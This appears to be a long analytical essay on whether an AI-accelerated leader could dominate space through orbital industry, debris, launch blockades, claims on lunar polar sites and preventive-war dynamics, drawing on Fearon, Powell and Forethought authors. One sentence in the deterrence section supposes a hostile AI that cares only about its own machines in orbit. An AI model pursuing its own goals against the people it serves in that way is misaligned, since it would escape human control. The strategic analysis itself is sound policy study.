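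Garretson argues that factories like these could rebuild a fleet even if an enemy had destroyed every launch site on Earth. He estimates that four Starships could deliver a simple electric launcher that could throw one tonne off the Moon every two hours. That is 4,380 tonnes a year, enough to match the mass of all today's active satellites in less than three years. But the launcher would supply mostly metal and solar cells, and a new satellite also needs chips.

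It is uncertain how long lunar industry would depend on Earth for those chips. Metzger and colleagues allowed about 20 years of remote-controlled work before the last imports stopped, so a site started in 2030 would still need Earth in the late 2040s unless transformative AI sped up the work. Garretson, who wants more spending on space industry, thinks that within a decade the United States could be able to limit the effects of a nuclear explosion in orbit. It could gain that ability well before a lunar industry was fully independent.

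Stockpiles would let a site survive a break in supply, but not grow much. Suppose a 10,000-tonne site replaces a tenth of its machinery each year and imports 5% of the mass of each new machine. It needs 50 tonnes of parts a year, so a stock of 500 tonnes would keep it running for ten years. Doubling the size of the site instead would use up the whole stock.

### Who is deterred

As long as most of the leader's industry is in low orbit, it has more to lose there than anyone else. A million computing satellites at $4 million each would be worth about $4 trillion, and one explosion might disable nearly all of them. A rival with a few hundred satellites would lose those too. But Payload, summarising an Atlantic Council report, notes that Russia may be more willing to accept damage to itself in orbit for strategic gains. Garretson makes a similar point about North Korea, which would lose almost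 nothing.

The leader would struggle to retaliate proportionately. Destroying the rival's few satellites would be a small punishment, while bombing its cities would be a huge escalation after an attack that might have killed nobody directly. A firm would be in an even weaker position because it would have to rely on its government to retaliate. According to Stein, Russian military writers already argue that commercial networks such as Starlink are legitimate targets.

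The Atlantic Council report therefore favours making attacks on satellites pointless rather than threatening to punish the attackers. Backups on the ground might achieve that for a small fleet that supports an army, but not for an owner whose income comes from orbit, because it would still lose the industry itself.

The threat would also work against a hostile AI that cared only about its machines in space, as long as they were in low orbit. It would work less well if the rival making it were building a large space industry of its own. China, for example, is launching big constellations, so each year it has more to lose in orbit and less reason to make orbit unusable.

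A rival could do less damage in this way as the leader moved production to the Moon and beyond. The leader would be most vulnerable before that move, when it had invested trillions of dollars in low orbit but still needed factories and launch sites on Earth to replace its satellites.

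## Whether a leader could close space to others

A lead in space would matter far more if the leader could keep everyone else out. Davidson's argument about space resources, in his essay for Forethought, depends on a winner-takes-all race, which this kind of exclusion could produce. In the discussion of Stone's *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, Davidson asked whether anything specific to settling the solar system would help the first arrival, beyond ordinary accelerating growth.

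Keeping rivals out of space would give a leader an advantage. If the leader's industry doubled every year, holding a rival back for ten years would leave that industry about 1,000 times as large as the rival's. The leader might hold rivals back with debris or weapons, or by occupying the best places first.

### Debris

In December 2025 Fin Moorhouse estimated for Forethought whether a cascade of collisions in low orbit could stop rockets from leaving Earth. In his model, the expected number of fatal collisions during a launch is

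E = nσvT,

where n is the number of dangerous fragments per cubic metre, σ the rocket's cross-section, v its speed relative to the fragments and T the time it spends among them. The chance of losing the rocket is 1 − e^(−E), which is almost equal to E when E is small.

Moorhouse estimates that about 10⁻¹¹ dangerous fragments now pass through each square metre of low orbit every second. A rocket with a cross-section of 100 m² takes about 500 seconds to climb from 250 to 1,250 km, so the expected number of hits per launch, E, is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, or one hit in 2 million launches. Satellites are in much more danger because they stay in orbit for years.

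| Debris in low orbit | Fatal collisions per launch | Launches lost | Fatal collisions per satellite per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.0000005 | 1 in 2 million | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| After a severe accidental cascade | 0.005 | 1 in 200 | 2 |
| The same, with 50 times the mass in orbit | 0.25 | 22 in 100 | 100 |

In the worst of these cases, 78% of launches would still succeed, so each successful launch would cost about 28% more. Satellites would last only a few days, which would ruin low orbit for the leader too.

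The 28% figure is probably too low for reusable rockets. A Starship that faced the same danger on the way down as on the way up would survive a round trip about 61% of the time, so it would last two or three flights on average. Few astronauts would accept those odds, but a state could still send machines.

A leader might also try to shut others in by deliberately spreading debris after sending its own machines beyond Earth. Moorhouse considers this a real concern, mainly because it would damage satellites, but thinks it would work poorly as a barrier. Rockets can carry shields with a thin outer sheet that shatters fragments and a wall behind it that stops the pieces. Other countries would probably also notice the preparations and could intervene or hurry to launch their own machines. Moorhouse calls his work a rough research note, and he is more confident about accidental cascades than deliberate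 ones.

### Shooting down rockets

Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?* suggests that there may be better ways to block launches than debris, and that militaries have very likely considered them when planning how to stop missiles in the boost phase, while their engines are still burning. A rocket bound for orbit is an easier target than a missile because its engines burn for eight or nine minutes instead of three to five.

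Suppose an interceptor flies at 4 km/s and the leader fires it 30 seconds after a rocket lifts off. If the rocket burns for 500 seconds, the interceptor can reach it from 1,880 km away. By the same formula as for missiles, about 33 interceptors in orbit would keep one within reach of the launch, compared with 367 for a missile that burns for 170 seconds. The Congressional Budget Office's design for stopping ten missiles has 7,800 interceptors, enough for a leader to fire two at each of more than 100 rockets launched together.

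The leader would also get more chances to intercept a spacecraft after it reached orbit. A satellite in low orbit would keep passing within range of other interceptors, and a Starship bound for the Moon would have to wait there for tankers to refuel it. A blockade could miss some rockets and still keep a rival's space industry small, whereas a missile shield fails badly if one warhead reaches a city. But the blockade would fail if it missed a complete seed factory, unless the leader could find and destroy the factory before it multiplied.

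A leader could therefore enforce a launch ban long before it could protect itself from nuclear missiles. The ban would be easy to start but dangerous to maintain, because the rival could fire at the interceptors from the ground, bomb the leader's launch sites in return, or explode a nuclear weapon in orbit. Fear of losing its own satellites might at first deter the rival from a nuclear explosion in orbit, but it would gradually run out of satellites because the ban would stop it from replacing them.

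A ban on every launch would also gradually weaken the rival's nuclear deterrent. Russia, for example, detects missile attacks with satellites that eventually need replacing. If the leader blocked replacements, Russian commanders might conclude that it was preparing a first strike. The leader could instead follow Dolman's advice and let peaceful traffic pass, but it would then have to inspect cargo on the rival's territory or guess what each rocket carried. The rival might put astronauts or another country's satellites on board to make the leader hesitate.

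The United States enforced a blockade against a nuclear power in October 1962, when its navy stopped further Soviet missiles from reaching Cuba and Soviet ships carrying weapons turned back. But the blockade lasted less than a month, and the Soviet Union removed the missiles already in Cuba after President Kennedy promised not to invade the island and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. A launch ban would require a rival to give up its future in space indefinitely. The leader would probably have to offer something large in return, such as a guaranteed share of what it took in space, and the race would no longer be winner-takes-all.

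A private firm can take the milder step of refusing to carry a competitor's machines. A refusal by SpaceX would seriously delay most companies and small countries, but it would not stop China, which has its own rockets. The American government could also overrule the refusal.

### The best places on the Moon

A leader might exclude others just by arriving first, if the useful places were few. The most likely example is the Moon's south pole. The Moon's axis is almost upright, so at the poles the Sun stays close to the horizon. Some high ridges there are sunlit for more than 80% of the year. The floors of nearby craters never get sunlight and are cold enough to keep ice. Machines could turn the ice into rocket fuel, air or drinking water, as CNN's *This year could mark a space-race tipping point* (2026) explains.

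Mehta (2026), in *Can we avoid land-grabs on the Moon through physics and geology*, lists American, Chinese, European and Indo-Japanese missions planned to explore at or near latitudes of 85 to 89 degrees south. The area south of 85 degrees covers about 72,000 km², roughly the size of the Republic of Ireland and 0.2% of the Moon's surface. Some of the best-lit spots within it are only a few hundred metres across.

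Both governments are hurrying to land astronauts on the Moon. NASA hopes to do so in 2028 and China before 2030, according to Newsweek's *NASA Chief Warns China Is Closing Gap in ‘New Space Race’*. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, was openly relieved when China postponed its robotic Chang'e 7 mission to the lunar south pole (Rochefort (2026), in *Course à la Lune*).

NASA plans to mark out its own site with three or four small "MoonFall" drones, which a spacecraft will deliver in 2028. Their resting places will define a perimeter. Carlos Garcia-Galan, who runs the Moon base programme, expects the base to spread over hundreds of square miles. In PBS's *NASA shares plans to construct moon base*, he looks forward to being able to say "we're permanently here and we're not giving it up". In WDEF's *NASA lays out moon base plans with landers, buggies and drones*, Isaacman describes the markers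 as a way of respecting other countries' equipment.

One base of 300 square miles would take up about 1% of the region south of 85 degrees, and about 93 would fill it. A leader that started with one base and doubled its total every year would reach 93 in six or seven years.

### Orbits, frequencies and sunlight

Radio frequencies and positions in geostationary orbit are scarce too. The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency that coordinates them, generally gives priority to whoever files first. It can't physically stop anyone from transmitting, and it doesn't regulate laser links. In 1976 several equatorial countries, including Colombia and Indonesia, claimed the stretches of geostationary orbit above their territory. Other governments ignored the claims and kept launching satellites.

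An operator with a large fleet could crowd others out without making any legal claim. The dawn–dusk orbits that suit data centres follow a single ring around the Earth at each altitude. Suppose SpaceX put all one million of its authorised computing satellites into such orbits between 600 and 800 km, spaced 10 km apart along each ring. They would fill about 225 rings, less than a kilometre apart in altitude, leaving hardly any safe room for a competitor.

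The competitor could use an ordinary orbit at the same height, where its satellites would be in the Earth's shadow up to about a third of the time. It would need roughly 55% more solar panels, plus batteries. This would put the competitor at a disadvantage but would not shut it out.

A Dyson swarm could deprive others of sunlight, because collectors near the Sun shade everything farther out. Building closer to the Sun also takes less material, since surrounding it at Mercury's average distance requires less than a sixth of the collector area needed at Earth's distance. Ordinary solar cells couldn't work much closer than Mercury, because a flat black panel at a tenth of Earth's distance would reach about 770 °C.

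A leader's solar collectors would block much of a rival's sunlight only late in the swarm's construction. A swarm that covers 1% of the sky around the Sun dims collectors behind it by an average of 1%, which a rival would barely notice. At the pace of Armstrong and Sandberg's Mercury scheme, that swarm would be complete less than five years later. Its owner would then control nearly all the Sun's energy and would have to leave a gap to keep the Earth from going dark.

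### What the law allows

The Outer Space Treaty forbids states to appropriate the Moon or any other body in space by claiming sovereignty, occupying it or any other means. It also gives all states free access to every part of those bodies. Governments must authorise and supervise their companies' activities, so most lawyers think a company can't claim land on the Moon either.

The treaty doesn't mention ownership of extracted material. The United States passed a law in 2015 that lets its citizens own and sell resources they extract in space, while stating that this gives the country no claim to the ground. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have since passed similar laws. Supporters compare this to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch but no part of the ocean. A company could therefore remove all the ice from a crater without owning the crater. The Moon Agreement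 of 1979 would have made such resources the common heritage of mankind, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it.

The Artemis Accords, principles that the United States drew up in 2020, also accept resource extraction. In October 2026, Uzbekistan became the 77th country to sign them (Shaw, *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*, 2026). The Accords are not legally binding and cover only governments' civil activities, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Latvia and Jordan Join Artemis Accords* (2026).

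The Accords' most contentious idea is the "safety zone", an area around a site where normal work or an accident "could reasonably cause harmful interference". *NASA takes steps toward building Moon Base* (2026) notes that NASA and China have never formally discussed such zones. The zones have a practical purpose, because a lander's exhaust can throw dust many kilometres where there is no air to slow it. But Mehta asks who will decide how big the zones are and how long they last. Under the Accords, a zone should end when the work does, so the zone around a permanent base might never end.

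China and Russia are planning their own lunar base and have not signed the Accords. In 2020, Russia's space agency compared an American order on space resources to an attempt to seize other planets. China presented its views on lunar resources to the United Nations in 2024. Mehta considers this a promising basis for talks, although it also made China's differences with the Accords clearer. American law largely prevents NASA from working with China directly. Some researchers want a moratorium on industrial use of the Moon to protect its environment (Pultarova (2026), in *Don't turn the moon into the Wild West, scientists warn*). A moratorium would hold back both leaders and followers if everyone observed it.

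These rules would do little to stop a determined leader. It could gradually surround the best sites with safety zones and defend each one as a reasonable precaution. Any state can also leave the Outer Space Treaty a year after giving notice. But the treaty would still make an open claim to the whole Moon clearly illegal, which would give other governments an agreed reason to resist it.

### Whether second-best places are good enough

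A rival shut out of the polar ridges could build elsewhere on the Moon. Unless it had a nuclear reactor or a great deal of stored energy, its industry would take about twice as long to double because of the two-week nights. If that handicap lasted 20 years, an industry that doubled every year would grow about 1,000 times as much as one that doubled every two years.

But the leader would soon use up the ridges. A kilometre of ridge lined with panels 20 metres high would produce at most about 8 megawatts, enough for four or five of the 1.7-megawatt factories in NASA's 1980 design. Suppose the ridges had room for 32 factories. A leader that started with one would reach 32 in five years, while a rival on ordinary ground would take ten. After that, the leader would have to build on ordinary ground too, so its lead would stay at five years, with an industry five to six times as large as its rival's.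 The rival could remove most of this serious advantage by bringing reactors.

The Moon's polar ice is also replaceable. Lunar soil contains oxygen everywhere, and some asteroids contain water. A carbon-rich asteroid a kilometre across would hold nearly 80 million tonnes of water if water made up a tenth of its mass. Ceres, the largest object in the asteroid belt, probably contains more water than all the fresh water on Earth. Asteroids are much harder to reach than the Moon, so whoever controlled the polar ice could make fuel sooner and, for some years, more cheaply.

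Abundance protects a late starter less in the long run, because an industry that keeps doubling uses up most of any stock in its last few doublings. The asteroid belt has a mass of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ tonnes, and an industry that began with 1,000 tonnes would need 51 doublings to turn all of it into machinery. If industry doubled every year, a rival that started 40 years late would find more than 99.9% of the belt untouched. But in the remaining 11 years, the rival could grow to only about two million tonnes, roughly a trillionth of the belt, before the leader took the rest without using force.

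## Whether rivals would let a lead mature

A late starter in space could lose almost everything without a fight, but only if the leader keeps its lead for years or decades. During that time rivals could copy the leader's machines, bargain for a share or attack, unless they failed to notice what the leader was building.

### Copying the leader

Countries that are behind can often grow faster than the leader by adopting existing technology, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. Davidson, in the Forethought essay on outgrowing the world, expects much of this diffusion after transformative AI. AI would supply mental work, which is worth most when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, and most of those are outside the United States. American AI companies would therefore compete to sell AI that directs German workers in German factories. Many of the first advanced robots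 would be abroad, and so would the next generation that they built. The American government could ban these sales, but its companies would lose revenue and might lose customers to China.

Space is a partial exception because the Moon has no foreign factories, and a rival can't buy a lunar machine and take it apart. But the leader would develop and test its machines on Earth, where rivals could obtain the designs. Suppose this work takes ten years, and a rival that has the finished design lands its own seed two years after the leader. If industry doubles every year, the leader's industry will be four times as large as the rival's. If the rival had to repeat all ten years of work after the leader landed, the leader's industry would be 1,024 times as large.

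The *AI 2027* co-author who argued with Davidson about speed expects copying to fail, because people leak secrets and study foreign products at human speed. If AI made progress 100 times faster than normal, a product that took engineers six months to understand would be obsolete before they could make it. And once AI did the research, few people would know any secrets to sell. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* contrasts this with the Industrial Revolution, when spies had decades to steal from an entire economy. A company hoarding its ideas during an AI boom might have to protect them for only a few months or years, though it would earn less than a competitor that sold its inventions.

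Davidson replied that the copiers would have AI too. If AI speeds up invention a hundredfold, it should speed up copying at least as much, since a copier starts with clues. The critic agreed, provided the rival's AI was about as good. Davidson accepted that a country six months behind when progress was fastest might copy too slowly. He expected it to get equally good AI once progress levelled off, and thought it might then catch up if industry still had years of growth ahead. Industry on the Moon probably would still have years of growth ahead, since it would start small and have to be tested there.

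China is much closer to the United States in AI than in rockets. It first recovered the first stage of an orbital rocket on 10 July 2026, when a net on a platform at sea caught a Long March 10B booster (Zhang, *Nation nails reusable rocket landing in stunning sea catch*, 2026). Its first recovery on land followed in August (ABC News, *China recovers rocket stage on land for first time*, 2026). Wall reported a plan to fly the Long March booster again by the end of the year (*Making history! China lands rocket during an orbital launch for 1st time*, 2026). By early December neither booster had flown again, though the Chinese company LandSpace had requalified all nine engines from the August flight (Nexithon Technologies, *China Recovered Two Rockets in 40 Days*, 2026).

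SpaceX first landed a booster in December 2015 and reflew one in March 2017, so China is about ten years behind on both. In AI, the best Chinese models trail the best public American ones by months, although American companies have stronger unreleased models. Forethought's essay cites the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 as an example of copying, because its developers used and improved on American training techniques. Better AI could help China close the gap in rockets too, but engineers would still have to build and fly them.

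### Why early war can be rational

War destroys things both sides want, so there is usually a settlement both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) explains why rational governments may still fail to reach one. They may misjudge each other's strength or resolve, and have reasons to bluff. They may also be unable to trust each other to keep the deal.

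A state that is about to become much stronger would like to promise not to exploit its strength, and its rival might accept that promise if it could rely on it. But no court or police force can hold the stronger state to its word. The rival therefore compares fighting now with the terms it will have to accept later. Fearon stresses that the rival may attack even if it never expects the other state to attack it, because it fears the peace that will follow the shift in power.

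Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a simple condition. Suppose a war would destroy a fraction d of whatever the two states are disputing, and the leader's chance of winning is about to rise by Δ. If both states care enough about the long run, the rival prefers to fight now when

Δ(1 − d) > d.

If war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, the rival fights when the leader's chance of winning is about to rise by more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half or more, no shift is large enough to make the rival fight, since a probability can't rise by more than 100 points. A full nuclear war would probably destroy more than half, so in this model nuclear weapons protect a rising leader as well as its rivals.

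A rival has less destructive options than full nuclear war, such as sabotaging launch sites or exploding one nuclear weapon in orbit. Powell's model describes a fight to the finish, so it fits these attacks only loosely, but they are more tempting because the rival would expect to lose less. They could also lead to the larger war that both sides wanted to avoid.

The speed of the shift also matters, because when power shifts slowly, the two sides can renegotiate and make small concessions every year. Powell finds that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides would save by not fighting. An industry that doubled every month would leave much less time for new agreements than one that doubled every year.

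A missile shield could produce this kind of sudden shift. If the number of interceptors doubled every year, the shield would grow from an eighth of its planned size to full size in three years. Halfway through, a rival could still get many missiles past it, or disable much of it by exploding a nuclear bomb in orbit. Once complete, the shield might shoot down the rocket carrying the bomb, so the rival would have a strong reason to act before then.

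A lunar industry has no completion date, and factories on the Moon do not by themselves threaten anyone's missiles. A rival could stop them most easily at the start, when all the machines stood at one site and depended on a few launch pads. But the rival would also have the least evidence then that the factories would ever multiply, and so the weakest case for risking a war.

Fearon's example is Germany in 1914. German leaders were willing to risk a European war partly because they feared the growth of Russian military power. But they also seem to have hoped that Russia would back down, so Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the war.

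Burdette and Demelash apply similar reasoning to AI in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. According to the newsletter Import AI, they find an attack most likely if leaders expect explosive growth, decisive military advantages and a lasting reward for being first. A government that accepted the whole case for dominance through space would expect all three. However, *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) places Burdette's work among the studies that consider a preventive war over AI least likely.

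*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* uses Fearon's 1995 argument to conclude that war is a significant risk before one state develops superintelligence. But Fearon himself, in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that AI is unlikely to make a disarming strike or a near-perfect defence possible, so the possibility of either doesn't justify attacking first. A rival worried about its missiles could hide nuclear weapons in the oceans, in remote orbits or inside the leader's own country. That would be dangerous, but far less damaging than starting a war.

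Karl Mueller, another contributor to the same collection, warns that governments act on what they believe. A rival might therefore attack to stop a shield that would never have worked.

### The atomic monopoly and "Star Wars"

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until August 1949. By Fearon's logic it had a reason to attack, because the Soviet Union would grow much stronger once it had its own bomb. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to strike in 1947, according to Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, but President Truman did not. The United States had only 13 bombs in mid-1947, too few to be sure of stopping the Soviet army from overrunning western Europe.

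The American nuclear monopoly also brought less obedience than one might expect. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, before it had a bomb. Spies had supplied the American design, and the Soviets tested a close copy in 1949, although the Central Intelligence Agency had thought 1953 the most likely date. A leader can therefore lose its lead sooner than it expects, and may plan as if it had years left.

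In 1983, President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a missile shield nicknamed "Star Wars". Soviet leaders feared that the shield would support an American first strike. They worked on weapons that could defeat it and tried to stop it through negotiation. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons if the United States confined testing of the shield to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, but offered to share the finished defence. Gorbachev said he didn't believe the offer, because the Americans wouldn't even share milking machines.

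Russia responded similarly after the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Fearon's chapter describes Poseidon, a very long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences can't stop. He thinks Russia developed it partly because of concern about American missile defence.

These cases suggest that a worried rival is more likely to copy or counter a new weapon than to start a war. But in both cases the Soviet Union had time to respond. It ended the American nuclear monopoly within about four years, and the Strategic Defense Initiative never came close to stopping a large attack. We can't infer much from either case about how a rival would act if it expected to lose its deterrent within months.

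### What could make restraint credible

Patell and Guest consider how the United States could reassure rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Public promises would help only a little, because the gains from breaking them could be enormous. Even $1 trillion held as a guarantee might seem trivial to a state about to claim most of the solar system. American intentions might also change. A rival that trusted one president would have to wonder about the next, and about how nearly unlimited power would affect either.

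Patell and Guest therefore also discuss "foreclosure guarantees", actions that make it difficult or impossible for the leader to threaten a rival's survival later. The leader could partly provide such a guarantee through its choice of orbits for a missile shield. Interceptors that stayed within 40 degrees of the equator could cover North Korea, but those that fly at 4 km/s could not reach Russia's main missile fields, which are north of about 50 degrees. Moving them to more steeply tilted orbits would take more propellant than most satellites carry. The leader could launch new ones instead, but Russia would see them arriving. China would get no such reassurance, because its silo fields are at about the same latitude as North Korea.

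Inspection would be harder. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in Kreps and colleagues' collection, argue that arms control works badly when civilian and military technology are nearly identical, because inspectors would have to see a country's economic and military secrets. A lunar factory would raise the same problem if it could make both solar panels and interceptor parts. Inspectors could examine cargo at the few launch sites on Earth, but they would learn little about what the machines made after landing.

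Even when both sides accept inspection in principle, they can fail to reach an agreement because they dispute the order of steps. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control dangerous nuclear work everywhere. The United States would give up its own bombs only after the controls were in place, but the Soviet Union wanted it to destroy them first. Neither trusted the other to complete the deal.

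Shared ownership could avoid some of this difficulty if the leader handed over machines instead of promising future income. Fearon notes that a rising state can benefit from giving away part of its new strength, because this may save it from attack. Suppose the leader gave a rival a fifth of its lunar machines. If both sides' machines then multiplied at the same rate, the rival would keep a fifth of the total without relying on further payments. The leader could take the machines back only by force. The leader might still refuse to give them away, since the gift would end its hope of dominating the rival.

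Rivals can also share control by depending on each other's equipment. Russian engines help keep the International Space Station in orbit, while American solar panels supply much of the Russian section's electricity. The partnership continued after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. A rival that made essential chips for a lunar factory would share control of it in a similar way, but only until the factory could make its own chips.

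Patell and Guest point out that a rival will usually be unsure whether dominance is possible, whether the leader will achieve it and whether the leader would abuse it. The rival may also expect to catch up. Modest guarantees from the leader could therefore be enough to make waiting look safer than war, even if some doubts remain. A country could also prepare to withstand its rival's advances, a strategy that Frelinger and Mueller (2026) call "AGI Rideout" and recommend for the United States.

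### Hiding a build-up

A leader could avoid both bargaining and war if nobody understood what it was doing. Stone gave only about a 20% chance to the idea that the early stages of a Dyson swarm might pass for asteroid mining. The builder could say its collectors merely powered the mine. Thin collectors would be almost invisible edge-on, and the builder could choose an asteroid on the far side of the Sun from Earth.

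Hiding a collector by keeping it edge-on to Earth is difficult because it has to face the Sun to produce full power. From the asteroid belt, Earth always appears within about 30 degrees of the Sun, so a collector there that faces the Sun also mostly faces Earth. Nearer the Sun, a collector can face the Sun and be edge-on to Earth, but only at certain points in its orbit. A suspicious rival could also send a telescope to look from another direction.

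The collectors would also give off heat, because nearly all the sunlight they absorb eventually leaves as infrared light. At Earth's distance from the Sun, a 120-metre disc of collectors, the size of NASA's 1980 factory, would give off about 15 megawatts. A dark asteroid a kilometre across gives off nearly a gigawatt, so one such factory beside it would add less than 2% to the heat. After six doublings, the collectors would give off about as much heat as the asteroid. Heat might give rivals little warning early on, when they could most easily catch up.

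Launches would be much harder to hide. Early-warning satellites detect the exhaust of large rockets, and governments and amateurs track objects in orbit. Even a 1,000-tonne seed would take dozens of Starship flights. Observers could count the flights and see where the spacecraft went, though they couldn't see what was inside.

The project would also need chips, robots, test sites and skilled people. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. Officials hid its purpose from most of them and from the public, but Soviet spies had infiltrated it before the first atomic bomb test. AI could reduce the number of people who knew the plan, but suppliers would still notice very large orders.

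A leader could hide its intentions more easily than its factories. SpaceX already talks openly about making satellites on the Moon. If a company landed self-copying machines there under a licence to make solar panels, rivals would know about the machines but might disagree for years about whether they were a threat. If the disagreement lasted too long, governments might have to choose quickly between accepting the leader's position and using force.

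### Whether a firm could do it

Davidson's imagined company would have to double its $1 trillion of physical capital every month to overtake the rest of the world's $400 trillion in nine months. At Binder's central estimate of one doubling every ten and a half months, it would have only $1.8 trillion by then. Overtaking the rest of the world would take more than seven years, even if nobody else's capital grew.

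Davidson's company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI. It might get one by buying most of the world's computing power, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging its competitors. A company could decide as a single organisation which technologies to sell, which would give it an advantage over a country. But its government would have strong national security reasons to intervene, since so much industry could also produce weapons.

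SpaceX, which leads in rockets and satellites, is the obvious test case. Yet it can't launch from the United States without a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration, and it needs the FCC's permission to use radio frequencies. It leases its launch pads in Florida and California from NASA and the US Space Force, and US export controls prevent it from moving its rocket technology abroad without permission.

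The government could also take control of the company. President Wilson took over the American railways in December 1917 under a wartime law, and the government ran them until 1920. But when Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 without authority from Congress, the Supreme Court ruled against him within two months. A president who wanted to seize SpaceX would therefore have a much stronger legal case with authorization from Congress, which might well grant it if it believed the company was about to become more powerful than the country.

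Contracts give the government less control because it depends on SpaceX too. In June 2025, President Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies. Musk said SpaceX would retire the capsule that carries NASA's astronauts, then withdrew the threat within hours. The contracts largely survived, and SpaceX still flew nearly all of that year's larger national-security missions. A government with no other way to reach orbit can't easily punish its supplier by buying less, but its dependence also gives it a reason to take over the supplier.

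The Outer Space Treaty makes the United States responsible for what SpaceX does in space, and foreign governments would probably hold it responsible too. In 2021 China complained to the United Nations that its space station had twice had to avoid Starlink satellites. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, an AI company, as an extension of American power. A SpaceX factory on the Moon could therefore provoke China even if the American government did not control it.

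A company would have a better chance of dominating through its government than against it. Davidson suggests the company might make officials depend heavily on its services while lobbying against restrictions. If this succeeded, the company could have the state's launch sites, armed forces and nuclear deterrent behind it. Rivals would then have the same reasons to copy, bargain with or attack it as if the state had built the industry itself.
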